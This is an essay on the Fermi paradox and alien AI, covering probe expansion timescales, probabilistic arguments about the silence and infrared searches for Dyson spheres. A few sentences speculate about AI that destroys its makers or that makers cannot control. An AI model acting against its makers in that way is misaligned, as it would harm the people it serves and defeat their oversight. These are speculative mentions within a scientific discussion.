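# Alien Civilisations, Advanced AI and the Fermi Paradox

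## The argument and the background it needs

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many chances for technological civilisations to arise and the absence of any evidence of them. Our galaxy holds about 300 billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old. So far nobody has confirmed a signal, an artefact or a piece of large-scale engineering from another civilisation, and this lack of evidence is what writers on the subject call the silence. AI bears on it because some civilisations may have built self-improving AI, meaning AI that can design better versions of itself without its makers' help. Such AI might travel and build where its makers could not. The argument runs as follows:

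1. Other technological civilisations exist, or have existed.
2. Some of them build self-improving AI.
3. Some of those AIs spread through space or build on a very large scale.
4. There has been enough time for the effects to reach us.
5. We see no such effects.

Anyone who accepts statements 1 to 4 should expect to see effects of alien civilisations. We see none, so either at least one of the statements is false or holds in far fewer cases than it seems to, or the effects exist and we have missed them.

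### Fermi's question

The paradox takes its name from a remark that the physicist Enrico Fermi made over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones collected letters from the three physicists who ate with him, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. The conversation on the walk to lunch had been about flying saucers, and Konopinski remembered a *New Yorker* cartoon in which aliens carry off the city's trash cans. The magazine printed the cartoon on 20 May 1950, so the lunch probably took place that summer, although York guessed 1951.

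The three men remembered Fermi's words differently. Konopinski and Teller remembered "Where is everybody?", while York remembered Fermi asking whether the others ever wondered where everybody was. Teller flatly rejected the popular version, in which Fermi finishes a calculation and asks his companions, "If you are right, then where is everybody?" He remembered Fermi asking the question unexpectedly, and everyone laughing because they understood it at once. York recalled that Fermi then estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Fermi added that perhaps interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or civilisations do not last long enough, though York warned that his memory of this last part was hazy.

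The argument came later, in 1975, when Michael Hart reasoned that alien migrants could fill the galaxy in a few million years, and that since none are here, none exist. Frank Tipler soon made a similar case with machines in place of migrants. *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) therefore gives the question and the paradox separate histories, and finds the paradox's history much harder to trace.

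### Estimates, filters and traces

York's account of Fermi's estimate resembles the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed about a decade later. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven terms: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fraction of those on which life starts, the fraction of living worlds that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the average number of years, L, for which they stay detectable. Multiplying the first six terms gives a birth rate, the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. Multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time.

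Astronomers know the early terms of the Drake equation fairly well but hardly know the biological ones at all. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) found that published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) started instead from the silence and asked what it implies about the path from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. He listed nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached, and an explosion of colonies. If every step were reasonably likely, some civilisation among the billion trillion stars of the visible universe should have completed the last one, and we would see the results. Hanson concluded that one or more steps must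 be very improbable, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity may already have passed it by luck, but if it lies ahead, we probably will not get through.

A filter has to be severe to resolve the paradox. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, one that destroyed 99% of civilisations would do little to help. Out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 would remain.

Astronomers use the word technosignature for any observable evidence of technology, such as a radio signal, an artefact or excess infrared radiation. Technology can spread beyond the planet where it began. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) note in *The Case for Technosignatures* that Earth is the only planet in the solar system with obvious signs of life, but four planets have potentially detectable signs of technology, because our probes transmit from Venus, Mars and Jupiter.

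Very large projects should also give off waste heat, because any machine must eventually radiate away the energy it uses. The usual measure of such projects is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964 and others have since adjusted. It ranks civilisations by whether they use energy on the scale of a planet (Type I, about 10^16 watts), a star (Type II, about 10^26 watts) or a galaxy (Type III, about 10^36 watts). Humanity used about 1.7 × 10^13 watts in 2015, well short of Type I. Searches for the heat of Type III civilisations have so far confirmed none.

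### Why AI sharpens the paradox

A starship with a living crew needs air, food, medicine, heavy shielding and a society that holds together for the whole voyage, none of which a machine needs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes "seeds" that can be small and slow, lie dormant for very long periods, and be sent in such numbers that the effort can succeed even if most fail. Wright and colleagues agree that robots would have the easier journey, but they suspect that people overstate the difference, since a ship might carry genetic sequences in computer memory and grow its passengers on arrival.

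Sending a probe would take a modest amount of energy. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one hundredth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. That figure leaves out losses at launch and braking at the far end, and nobody knows whether ten kilograms could hold enough to start an industry. But a Type I civilisation uses that much energy in about five thousandths of a second, so even if the estimate is far too low, the probe would need only a small share of its energy.

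The argument also requires enough time for probes to cross the galaxy, which is ten billion years old and about 100,000 light years wide. A straight flight takes ten million years at a hundredth of the speed of light and one million at a tenth. Probes that stop at every star on the way take longer, so it matters whether they can copy themselves. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on.

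Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated such probes in a box of 200,000 stars, with engines that could reach only about Voyager 1's speed, or 0.00003 of the speed of light. A single probe that flew under its own power from each star to the nearest unvisited one needed about ten billion years to visit them all. When every probe released a copy at each stop, the time fell to between five and ten million years. When the probes also used each star's gravity to gain speed, it fell to about one million years.

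Nicholson and Forgan conclude that self-replicating probes could explore the galaxy fast enough for the paradox to stand. But their model generously assumes that copies are always perfect, that copying takes no extra time, and that every probe knows at once where all the others are going. The box they simulate is also a tiny part of the galaxy. At Voyager's speed, without any boost, a straight flight across the whole galaxy would take more than three billion years, a substantial fraction of the galaxy's age. So statement 4 is safest for probes a few hundred times faster than Voyager, which is faster than anything we have launched but still only a hundredth of the speed of light.

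To my mind the largest change that AI makes lies elsewhere, in how long machines may last.

Suppose one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every million years and lasts a thousand years. The Drake equation then gives an average of 0.001 civilisations at any one time, so the galaxy is almost always empty and we should expect silence. Yet over ten billion years the galaxy would have produced 10,000 civilisations. If some of them left machines that repair and copy themselves, those machines could still be running.

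*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) similarly concludes that searches would have a better chance of detecting a few very long-lived traces than a great many short-lived ones. Traces that last about a thousand years are detectable only if they are extremely common, or if something made them appear at the same time as us.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) adds that one successful launch of self-replicating probes might be enough to fill the universe, but suggests that this would not be so easy, because the limits on the long-term survival of living things may also apply to machines.

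All of this needs machines that can navigate, mine, build and repair without help. Superintelligence (ASI in some papers), which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, would make such machines easier to design but isn't strictly necessary. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes the work of the astronomer Michael Garrett, who thinks that AI usually ends civilisations early. He still expects that a post-biological civilisation, one whose dominant minds are machines, would be especially well suited to space travel.

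In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio expect machine minds to last for billions of years, but they don't think AI makes the puzzle much worse. They argue that natural selection favoured aggression and expansion in living things, and that machines that evolve without it may lead quiet, contemplative lives. That is a fair reason to doubt that every AI expands, but Statement 3 claims only that some do. Hanson observes that a few colonists are enough, even if everyone else stays at home.

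### How much the silence rules out

A short formula shows how many exceptions the silence can tolerate. Let E be the expected number of AIs that we should have noticed by now:

E = N × a × s × v

N is the number of civilisations old and near enough to matter, a is the fraction of them that build self-improving AI, s is the fraction of those AIs that spread or build on a large scale, and v is the fraction of those that we would have noticed. Unlike the N in the Drake equation, this N includes civilisations that have died out, since their machines may remain. A precedent for this kind of formula is *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2013), which combines a simplified Drake equation with a simple colonisation scheme and identifies the range of values for which the paradox definitely holds.

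Nobody knows the four numbers. For illustration, if N = 10,000, a = 0.1, s = 0.1 and v = 0.5, then 1,000 civilisations build self-improving AI, 100 of the AIs spread or build on a large scale, and we should have noticed 50 of them (E = 50). Each civilisation has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of producing an AI that we notice. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 10,000 does is 0.995^10,000, which is close to e^-50, or about 2 in 10^22. Sandberg and colleagues use the same approximation for the chance that a galaxy is empty. For silence to have at least a 5% chance, E must be about 3 or less, because e^-3 is about 0.05.

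So at least one of the example values must be too high, but we can't tell which, because the silence limits only their product. Dividing any one of them by 17 would be enough. Halving all four would almost be enough, since it brings E down to 3.1 and raises the chance of silence to 4.4%.

*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) restates the paradox as the question of why we do not see machines and AIs colonising the galaxy. It suggests that machines will not become conscious, because if they did, we would see them colonising it. But a small number of civilisations (a small N) would also explain why we see no such machines, whether or not machines become conscious. It is also unclear why a probe would need to be conscious to copy itself.

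The figure of e^-50 also depends heavily on the civilisations' outcomes being independent. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some physical obstacle stops every AI from spreading or building on a large scale. Then the chance of silence is at least one in ten, however large N is. Uncertainty about the inputs has a similar effect, so the tiny probability applies only to someone who is sure of all four numbers. If N is equally likely to be 10,000 or zero, for example, the chance of silence is at least one half.

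The main explanations of the silence differ in which factor they make small. The last column shows how far that factor must fall to bring E down to 3 if the other factors keep their example values.

| Proposal | Factor it makes small | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| No one else exists | N | 600 or less |
| Expansion has not reached us | N | 600 or less |
| Few civilisations build self-improving AI | a | 0.006 or less |
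| AI destroys its makers | a or s | 0.006 or less |
| AI cannot travel | s | 0.006 or less |
| AI stays home | s | 0.006 or less |
| AI is present but undetected | v | 0.03 or less |

An s of 0.006 means that 994 of every 1,000 AIs neither spread nor build on a large scale, even though their makers never met. Ivliev prefers the explanation that no sufficiently advanced civilisation arose close enough to reach us, because it does not require many separate civilisations to show the same restraint. An explanation based on a shared physical obstacle would not require it either.

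Two of the proposals depend on further assumptions. An AI that cannot or does not want to leave its star might still surround it with energy collectors, and we might see the waste heat. An expanding AI, one that spreads beyond its home star, counts towards E whether it acts on its makers' behalf or has outlived them. An AI that destroys its makers therefore lowers E only if the disaster comes before the AI can improve itself, or if the AI perishes too or never expands.

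## Would other civilisations build advanced AI?

Statement 2 of the argument holds that some civilisations build self-improving AI. Writers on the subject defend three different claims that are easy to confuse:

- At least one alien AI exists.
- Most technological civilisations build one.
- Most alien minds are machines.

For at least one alien AI to exist, a single civilisation must have built one that lasted. A large number of civilisations makes this much more likely, because each is another chance. It doesn't make it more likely that most civilisations build AI. For that to be true, something must lead more than half of them to do so, however many there are.

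Whether most alien minds are machines depends mainly on how long machines last. Suppose that a biological civilisation lasts B years, that a fraction a of civilisations build AI, and that the AI then lasts M years. If civilisations have been appearing at a steady rate for long enough, machine civilisations make up this share of all those that exist at any one time:

machine share = (a × M) / (a × M + B)

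If B is 1,000 years and M is a billion, machines are in the majority once a exceeds one in a million. If one civilisation in 100,000 builds AI, the machine share is 91%. So nearly all the galaxy's civilisations could be machines even if very few civilisations ever build AI. But the formula assumes that civilisations without AI die out after B years. If they also last a billion years, the machine share falls to roughly a.

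The formula also counts civilisations rather than minds. In an article for The Conversation, Rees suggests that an alien "civilisation" might be a single integrated intelligence. Such a machine civilisation would contain one mind, while a biological one might contain billions.

More than one alien civilisation must build advanced AI for the Fermi paradox to arise, but most need not. With the values from the earlier example, the chance of silence falls to about 5% once 60 of the 10,000 civilisations have built self-improving AI.

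### Why they might

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning does not depend on human biology, so it should apply to any species that builds such a machine.

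Good also saw a strong motive for building an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he admitted he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He thought a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He expected it too soon, forecasting that it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, according to Organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

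Other civilisations may not share human motives for building advanced AI. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) tried to find a motive that they would share. He began with how old civilisations could be. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first intelligent species in the universe could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. Dick then assumed that technological civilisations last for more than a century, and probably much longer. Over such periods, he expected cultural change, which is far faster than natural selection, to determine how minds develop.

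He proposed that one force dominates this change, which he called the Intelligence Principle. It holds that societies work above all to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that they will improve intelligence wherever they can. From this he derived a timetable that starts with a civilisation's first electronic computers. Its minds remain biological for about a century, may be mixtures of organism and machine between 100 and 1,000 years, and are almost certainly post-biological after that. Since the biological phase lasts about a thousand years and the machine phase could last a billion, Dick concluded that only one civilisation in a million is biological. The formula above gives the same answer if every civilisation makes the transition (a = 1).

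Dick's argument depends almost entirely on the Intelligence Principle, which has little support. He concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, and that he is extrapolating current trends using very general evolutionary ideas. His best reason is competition. *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids because it was more intelligent, and he expects a society that chooses not to become more intelligent to suffer for it. But this pressure depends on having rivals, so it would be much weaker for a species with a single government, or one whose societies never competed in this way. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, also relies on selection, but argues more cautiously that old societies "could" give way to super-AIs because such AIs are probably feasible and fitter.

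Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, argues from dates instead. Humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945. In a talk reported in Wall's *Electronic E.T.*, he said it makes no difference whether true AI arrives in 2100 or 2250, because either way a society that invents radio invents its own successors within a few centuries. He gave Gizmodo a shorter timeline of fifty years from radio to computers and another fifty to a hundred from computers to AI. If that is typical, biological civilisations are detectable by radio only briefly. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), Shostak warned that astronomers who search habitable planets for intelligence may be chasing "a very short-lived prey".

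The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this the "short window observation". In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she also gives reasons to expect machines to prevail once they exist. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. An AI can also copy itself to many places, keep backups and survive conditions that would kill an organism. However, her term "postbiological" also covers brains that a species has enhanced by purely biological means, so a galaxy of such brains would fit her prediction without containing any self-improving AI.

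A more serious weakness in Shostak's and Schneider's argument is that humans haven't completed the transition it describes. Schneider says that the transition may take only a few hundred years, judging from the human experience, "the only example we have". The time from radio to computers is known, but the time from computers to machine successors is still a forecast. A short transition also matters only for civilisations that complete it. An essay published by Caltech makes much the same argument but states the condition, saying that most of the intelligence in the universe is probably nonbiological *if* the step from biological to synthetic brains is common.

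Rees and Livio's version depends less on the timing of events on Earth. They argue in Scientific American that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that humans may already be close to those limits, and that computers do not share them. Machines may overtake us within a century or two and then continue to evolve for billions of years, so intelligence like ours would be a brief phase. Rees argues that the lifetime L in the Drake equation would be a few thousand years for organic civilisations and billions for their electronic descendants. There would then be more civilisations than people had thought, and most would be artificial.

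Limits on brains would give any intelligent species the same reason to want machines, which makes this a better argument than extrapolating from Earth's dates. Rees and Livio still need to assume that aliens evolved in a similar way to us. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé defends that assumption with the Copernican principle, the idea that Earth holds no special place in the universe. He reasons that if AI on Earth is not on an unusual path, and if that path ends in an AI that colonises the galaxy, we should expect the same to happen elsewhere, though neither condition has been established.

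### What large numbers can and cannot do

None of these arguments comes close to proving that most civilisations build AI. But someone who thinks each civilisation has only a small chance of building it may still be confident that at least one has.

Suppose there are 100 civilisations, each with an independent 5% chance of building self-improving AI. The chance that none builds it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.4%.

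Now suppose there is a 50% chance that some obstacle stops every civilisation, for instance because machines cannot think well enough to redesign themselves. The chance that at least one civilisation succeeds is zero if the obstacle exists and 99.4%, as before, if it doesn't. The overall chance is therefore 0.5 × 99.4%, or 49.7%.

| Civilisations | Chance of at least one AI if outcomes are independent | The same, with a 50% chance of a shared obstacle |
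|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Adding more civilisations brings the last column closer to 50% but never above it. Raising each civilisation's chance of building advanced AI doesn't lift this limit either. If each had a 10% chance when the obstacle was absent, the figure for 100 civilisations would rise only from 49.7% to just under 50%. In general, if we assign probability q to an obstacle that stops every civilisation, we can assign at most 1 − q to the existence of an alien AI.

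It is therefore important to ask what could stop every civilisation from building advanced AI. Dick assumes that machines can match human intelligence, though he acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. If machines cannot, no civilisation could build ones that do, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Most other proposed obstacles would stop only some civilisations, so the more civilisations there are, the more likely it is that at least one would overcome them.

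### Why they might not

A species may be intelligent without having much technology. *The Great Filter* lists humanity's current stage as a separate step from tool use and big brains, and work on planetary environments suggests reasons some species would never reach it. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) points out that fire needs far more oxygen in the air than complex animals do. A planet could therefore support a rich biosphere in which nothing burns. Its inhabitants could not fire bricks or smelt metal, and would struggle to develop computers. Other gases can support combustion, but often only in an unusual and problematic atmosphere, such as one rich in fluorine.

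Oceans raise a similar difficulty. Ocean worlds, which have no continents, appear to be common in the Milky Way. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) found that if such worlds were as good as land at producing technological species, the odds of one arising on land, as humans did, would be between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. To avoid treating humanity as such an extreme exception, they suggest that technological intelligence arises much less often in oceans, that oceans remain suitable for it for a much shorter time, or that few ocean worlds have the right conditions.

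Naudé uses the Copernican principle to argue that alien AI should be common. Lingam and colleagues start from the same principle but find a reason to think that a large class of habitable worlds produces little technology. The principle therefore constrains the answer less than either use might suggest. In any case, a species without fire or metal is not a technological civilisation, so obstacles to either reduce N, the number of civilisations, but do not change a.

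Other civilisations may develop technology but end or stagnate before they build AI. Natural disasters seem too rare to make much difference. Dick reports an estimate that an asteroid or comet large enough to bring down civilisation strikes Earth about once every 300,000 years, or a chance of about 0.3% in any thousand years. Civilisations may be more dangerous to themselves. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Dick also cites, gave humanity a 70% chance of surviving another five centuries. If that risk stayed constant, 49% of civilisations like ours would survive for a thousand years, by which time Dick expects nearly all of them to be post-biological. The silence would be unsurprising if a were 0.006, but that would require fewer than 8% of civilisations to survive each period of five centuries.

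The likelihood of stagnation is harder to quantify. Dick says that even the most conservative technological civilisations on Earth have not stood still. But he also says that the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, and humans built electronic computers only in the last century of that time. A species elsewhere might remain at a comfortable earlier stage for far longer. Dick's timetable is not evidence against this, because it begins when a civilisation already has computers.

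A civilisation could also decide not to build advanced AI for fear of losing control of it. Good said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, but only if it were docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Dick quotes a 1966 warning by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway that any society that develops highly intelligent machines must resign itself to their rule. The only alternative they saw was to keep the machines distinctly less intelligent than their makers, and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals.

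Dick replies that moral objections may lose their force over the long run. Arithmetic gives this some support, because a ban fails if a single builder succeeds. If there is a 10% chance in each century that somebody breaks the ban, the chance that it holds for 10,000 years is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But the risk may fall over time, because a society that has enforced a ban for a thousand years may have become very good at it, or may no longer contain anyone who wants to break it. A few civilisations could plausibly adopt a ban and keep it permanently, but it is much harder to believe that nearly all of them would.

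Finally, self-improvement may level off. Good never established how much each generation of machines would gain. If every redesign made a machine 10% more capable, it would be about 117 times as capable after fifty redesigns. But if the first redesign added half of the machine's original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the machine would improve for ever without becoming even twice as capable as it was at the start. Smithsonian Magazine mentions a weaker objection, from scientists who think that machines can become only as smart as their designers. Programs now beat all humans at chess and Go, including the people who wrote them, so this looks wrong as a general rule.

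A low ceiling of this kind could apply to everyone, so it is a candidate for the shared obstacle. It would have to be very low to explain the silence. An AI that stopped improving at twice human ability might well be able to run mines, factories and spacecraft, and the paradox requires nothing more of it. (Whether engineering itself levels off before anyone can cross interstellar space is a separate matter.)

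These obstacles could also combine. If early collapse, abstention and technical limits were independent, and each stopped 82% of the civilisations that faced it, only about 0.6% would get past all three. With the other values from the earlier example, that would be enough to explain the silence. But 82% is a high rate for a single obstacle, and nobody has evidence for rates that high.

### What one unfinished case can tell us

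All our knowledge of technological civilisations comes from a short part of one planet's history. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), which uses Earth as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets, cautions that alien technology may not resemble ours. Other civilisations may also invent things in a different order. Radio, computers and AI came close together on Earth, but that may be partly due to human economics, wars or luck.

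As of October 2026, Earth does not have self-improving AI in the sense used here, because people still direct AI research, though AI now does a good deal of it. Developers use AI to write code and run experiments, and some want to automate the rest. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Earth's case therefore shows that a civilisation can start trying to build self-improving AI about eighty years after its first electronic computers, but it does not yet show that the attempt can succeed.

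If people build self-improving AI, that single success would prove that no law of nature forbids it. Someone who had put the chance of a universal obstacle at 50% would have to lower it to zero, and their estimate of the chance that at least one of 100 other civilisations has built such an AI would rise from 49.7% back to 99.4%.

If humanity built self-improving AI, that would also be some evidence about how often civilisations with computers succeed in doing so. Our success would have had a 0.6% chance if only 6 in 1,000 of them ever succeeded, and a 60% chance if 600 in 1,000 did. It would therefore favour the higher figure by 100 to 1, provided that humanity is a fair sample of these civilisations. It would be almost no evidence about how many species develop computers, because only a species that already has them is likely to be asking.

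## What searches for alien technology have ruled out

Any explanation of why we haven't detected alien civilisations has to fit the results of past searches, which have been patchy. These searches nearly rule out AI that uses most of the starlight in a nearby galaxy. They put only loose limits on AI that encloses single stars, and they hardly constrain anything smaller.

### Why large projects glow

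In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that absorb starlight, and that astronomers could look for the heat they give off. Such an arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, even if it is a swarm of separate collectors. An AI might use one to power computers or factories. It would give off about the same amount of heat whatever its use, because it would grow hotter until it radiated as much energy as it absorbed.

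This gives a simple way to work out its temperature. Suppose that a sphere of radius R absorbs a star's whole output, L, and radiates it from its outer surface. Each square metre of a perfect radiator at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10^-8. The surface area is 4πR², so the sphere is in balance when 4πR² × σT⁴ = L, or

T = (L / 4πσR²)^(1/4)

The Sun emits 3.83 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth is 1.496 × 10^11 metres away from it. A sphere of that radius built around the Sun would have to radiate about 1,360 watts from every square metre, so its temperature would be 394 K, or 121 °C. It would shine most strongly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A distant astronomer would see none of the Sun's visible light but would receive the same total power as infrared radiation.

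A larger sphere is cooler, because it spreads the same power over a larger area. A sphere at 100 times the Earth's distance from its star has 10,000 times the area of one at the Earth's distance, and its temperature is ten times lower, about 39 K instead of 394 K. Its emission peaks near 74 micrometres. The main surveys use data from NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in four bands centred on 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. The 394 K sphere emits about 91% of its power at wavelengths below 25 micrometres, the 39 K sphere only about 0.03%. A builder with enough material for the larger sphere could therefore use all of its star's output and still escape detection in these surveys.

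Energy can also leave a civilisation in forms other than heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) balances the starlight a civilisation absorbs, plus any energy it generates itself, against its waste heat and the energy it disposes of in other ways. A powerful beam aimed out of the galaxy would be one of those other ways. However, an AI could hide a large project like this only by getting rid of most of its energy, which would leave little for ordinary work such as computing or manufacturing.

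### Whole galaxies

Griffith and colleagues looked for Type III civilisations, which use energy on the scale of a galaxy. They had a reason to expect these to be no rarer than civilisations that had enclosed only one star. Humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about 10^17, while our most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. If that is any guide, a species learns to reach other stars long before it can enclose its own, and a galaxy with one Dyson sphere should soon have a great many. (The comparison counts distance alone. A probe also has to work when it gets there.)

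WISE resolved about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind covered. Griffith and colleagues began with 202,851 sources that looked extended at 12 micrometres. They removed faulty detections and crowded regions of our own galaxy, then inspected images of the remaining 75,846. For the reddest, they estimated the fraction of starlight coming out as heat, assuming the heat came from material at 100 to 600 K.

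No galaxy was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%. Dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat, and galaxies that are forming many stars are full of dust, so this brightness doesn't make the fifty good candidates for alien technology. One of them is Arp 220, a well-studied galaxy in the middle of a merger.

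Finding no galaxies above the 85% mark among 100,000 would limit them, at 95% confidence, to about 3 in 100,000. Even if all fifty of the others were artificial, they would amount to one galaxy in 2,000. These figures are rough. Griffith and colleagues call their own limit "zeroth-order" and left a rigorous count of the galaxies for later work. The colour cuts they used to remove stars also removed many elliptical galaxies. That is unfortunate because ellipticals often have little dust, and waste heat of just a few per cent of the starlight would stand out in a dust-free galaxy.

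The thresholds matter more than the exact number of galaxies. An AI that enclosed one in ten of the 300 billion stars in a galaxy like ours, choosing stars of all kinds, would have built 30 billion Dyson spheres and still be far below the 50% threshold. So the survey is strong evidence against AI that uses nearly everything, but weak evidence against AI that uses much less.

### Single stars

Astronomers can check nearby stars one by one. Griffith and colleagues report that earlier searches by Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson sphere around 545 stars within about 80 light years. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, has since extended the search to far more stars.

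The project's first study, in 2022, compared the visible light of more than 100 million stars, measured by the European satellite Gaia, with their infrared light in the WISE data, and worked out what fraction had too much infrared. Treating all of these as possible Dyson spheres gives an upper limit on how common such spheres can be. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos – II*, put the strictest limit at about one star in 100,000 and say that the limit varies with the sphere's distance, its temperature and how much of the star it covers. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, add that the study reached about 16,000 light years, but that its limits were relatively weak except for spheres that cover nearly the whole star.

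Even one in 100,000 leaves plenty of room. If that limit held throughout the galaxy, it would still permit three million Dyson spheres.

This changes v, the fraction of AIs that we would have noticed, in the formula E = N × a × s × v. The earlier example set v at 0.5, which is much too high for an AI that encloses a single star and never leaves. The 100 million stars in the 2022 study are about one in 3,000 of the galaxy's total, so a sphere around a star chosen at random would have about a 0.0003 chance of being in the sample. If 100 AIs had each built one, E would be about 0.03, and we should expect to detect none of them. An AI that enclosed 10,000 stars at random would have about three of them in the sample, but astronomers would still have to distinguish those three from stars with natural dust.

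Suazo and colleagues searched for partial Dyson spheres among about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They kept the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres and compared each with 220,745 models of a star inside a partial Dyson sphere. The modelled spheres had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and intercepted at least a tenth of the starlight. About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models well. The team then used a neural network to remove stars in dusty nebulae, ran other checks that removed many stars that were probably young, variable or double, and kept only clear detections, which left 368. They examined images of all 368 and rejected 361, including 328 whose light overlapped with that of a neighbouring object.

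That left seven stars, all M dwarfs, which are small, dim and red. Their extra infrared light was consistent with Dyson spheres at 100 to 275 K that intercepted 3% to 16% of the starlight (a finer set of models allowed values below a tenth). Warm dust could produce the same glow, but astronomers had never seen such bright, warm debris discs around ordinary M dwarfs. Suazo and colleagues stressed that it was too early to attribute the glow to Dyson spheres.

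The search was far more sensitive to spheres around bright stars than around dim ones. At 1,000 light years, a 300 K sphere that caught a tenth of a Sun-like star's light would be about 100 times brighter at 12 micrometres than the faintest source WISE could reliably detect. Most stars in the galaxy are M dwarfs, and the same kind of sphere around an M dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's luminosity would be ten times too faint to detect reliably at that distance.

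The filters could also have rejected a real sphere. Suazo and colleagues acknowledge that their check for variable stars would reject a swarm with collectors large enough to make its star flicker. Any of the 328 sources that overlapped with a neighbour could also have had a sphere. So the search was a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't show that the other five million stars have no spheres.

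### What became of the seven candidates

WISE images blur a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a distant galaxy lies within a star's blur, its light adds to the star's. Some galaxies have so much dust around a bright central black hole that they are faint in visible light but very bright in the mid-infrared. Visible-light images then show only the star, while WISE also records the heat from the galaxy's dust.

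Candidate G was the first to be ruled out. Radio surveys had picked up sources near candidates A, B and G, which was suspicious because few M dwarfs emit steady radio waves at detectable levels. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion traced the source near G to a galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star. They detected no radio emission from the star itself.

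Zackrisson and colleagues then observed candidates D and E in July and September 2025 with the James Webb Space Telescope, which produces much sharper images. A real sphere with the right temperature would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds across at that distance, far too small for even Webb to separate from its star. The images showed a second object about one arcsecond from each star. Spectra placed both objects billions of light years away. One is probably a galaxy with a dust-shrouded black hole, and the other a dusty galaxy forming stars rapidly. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light from D and 10% of the light from E. Where the team could measure the stars separately, the stars had no clear infrared excess.

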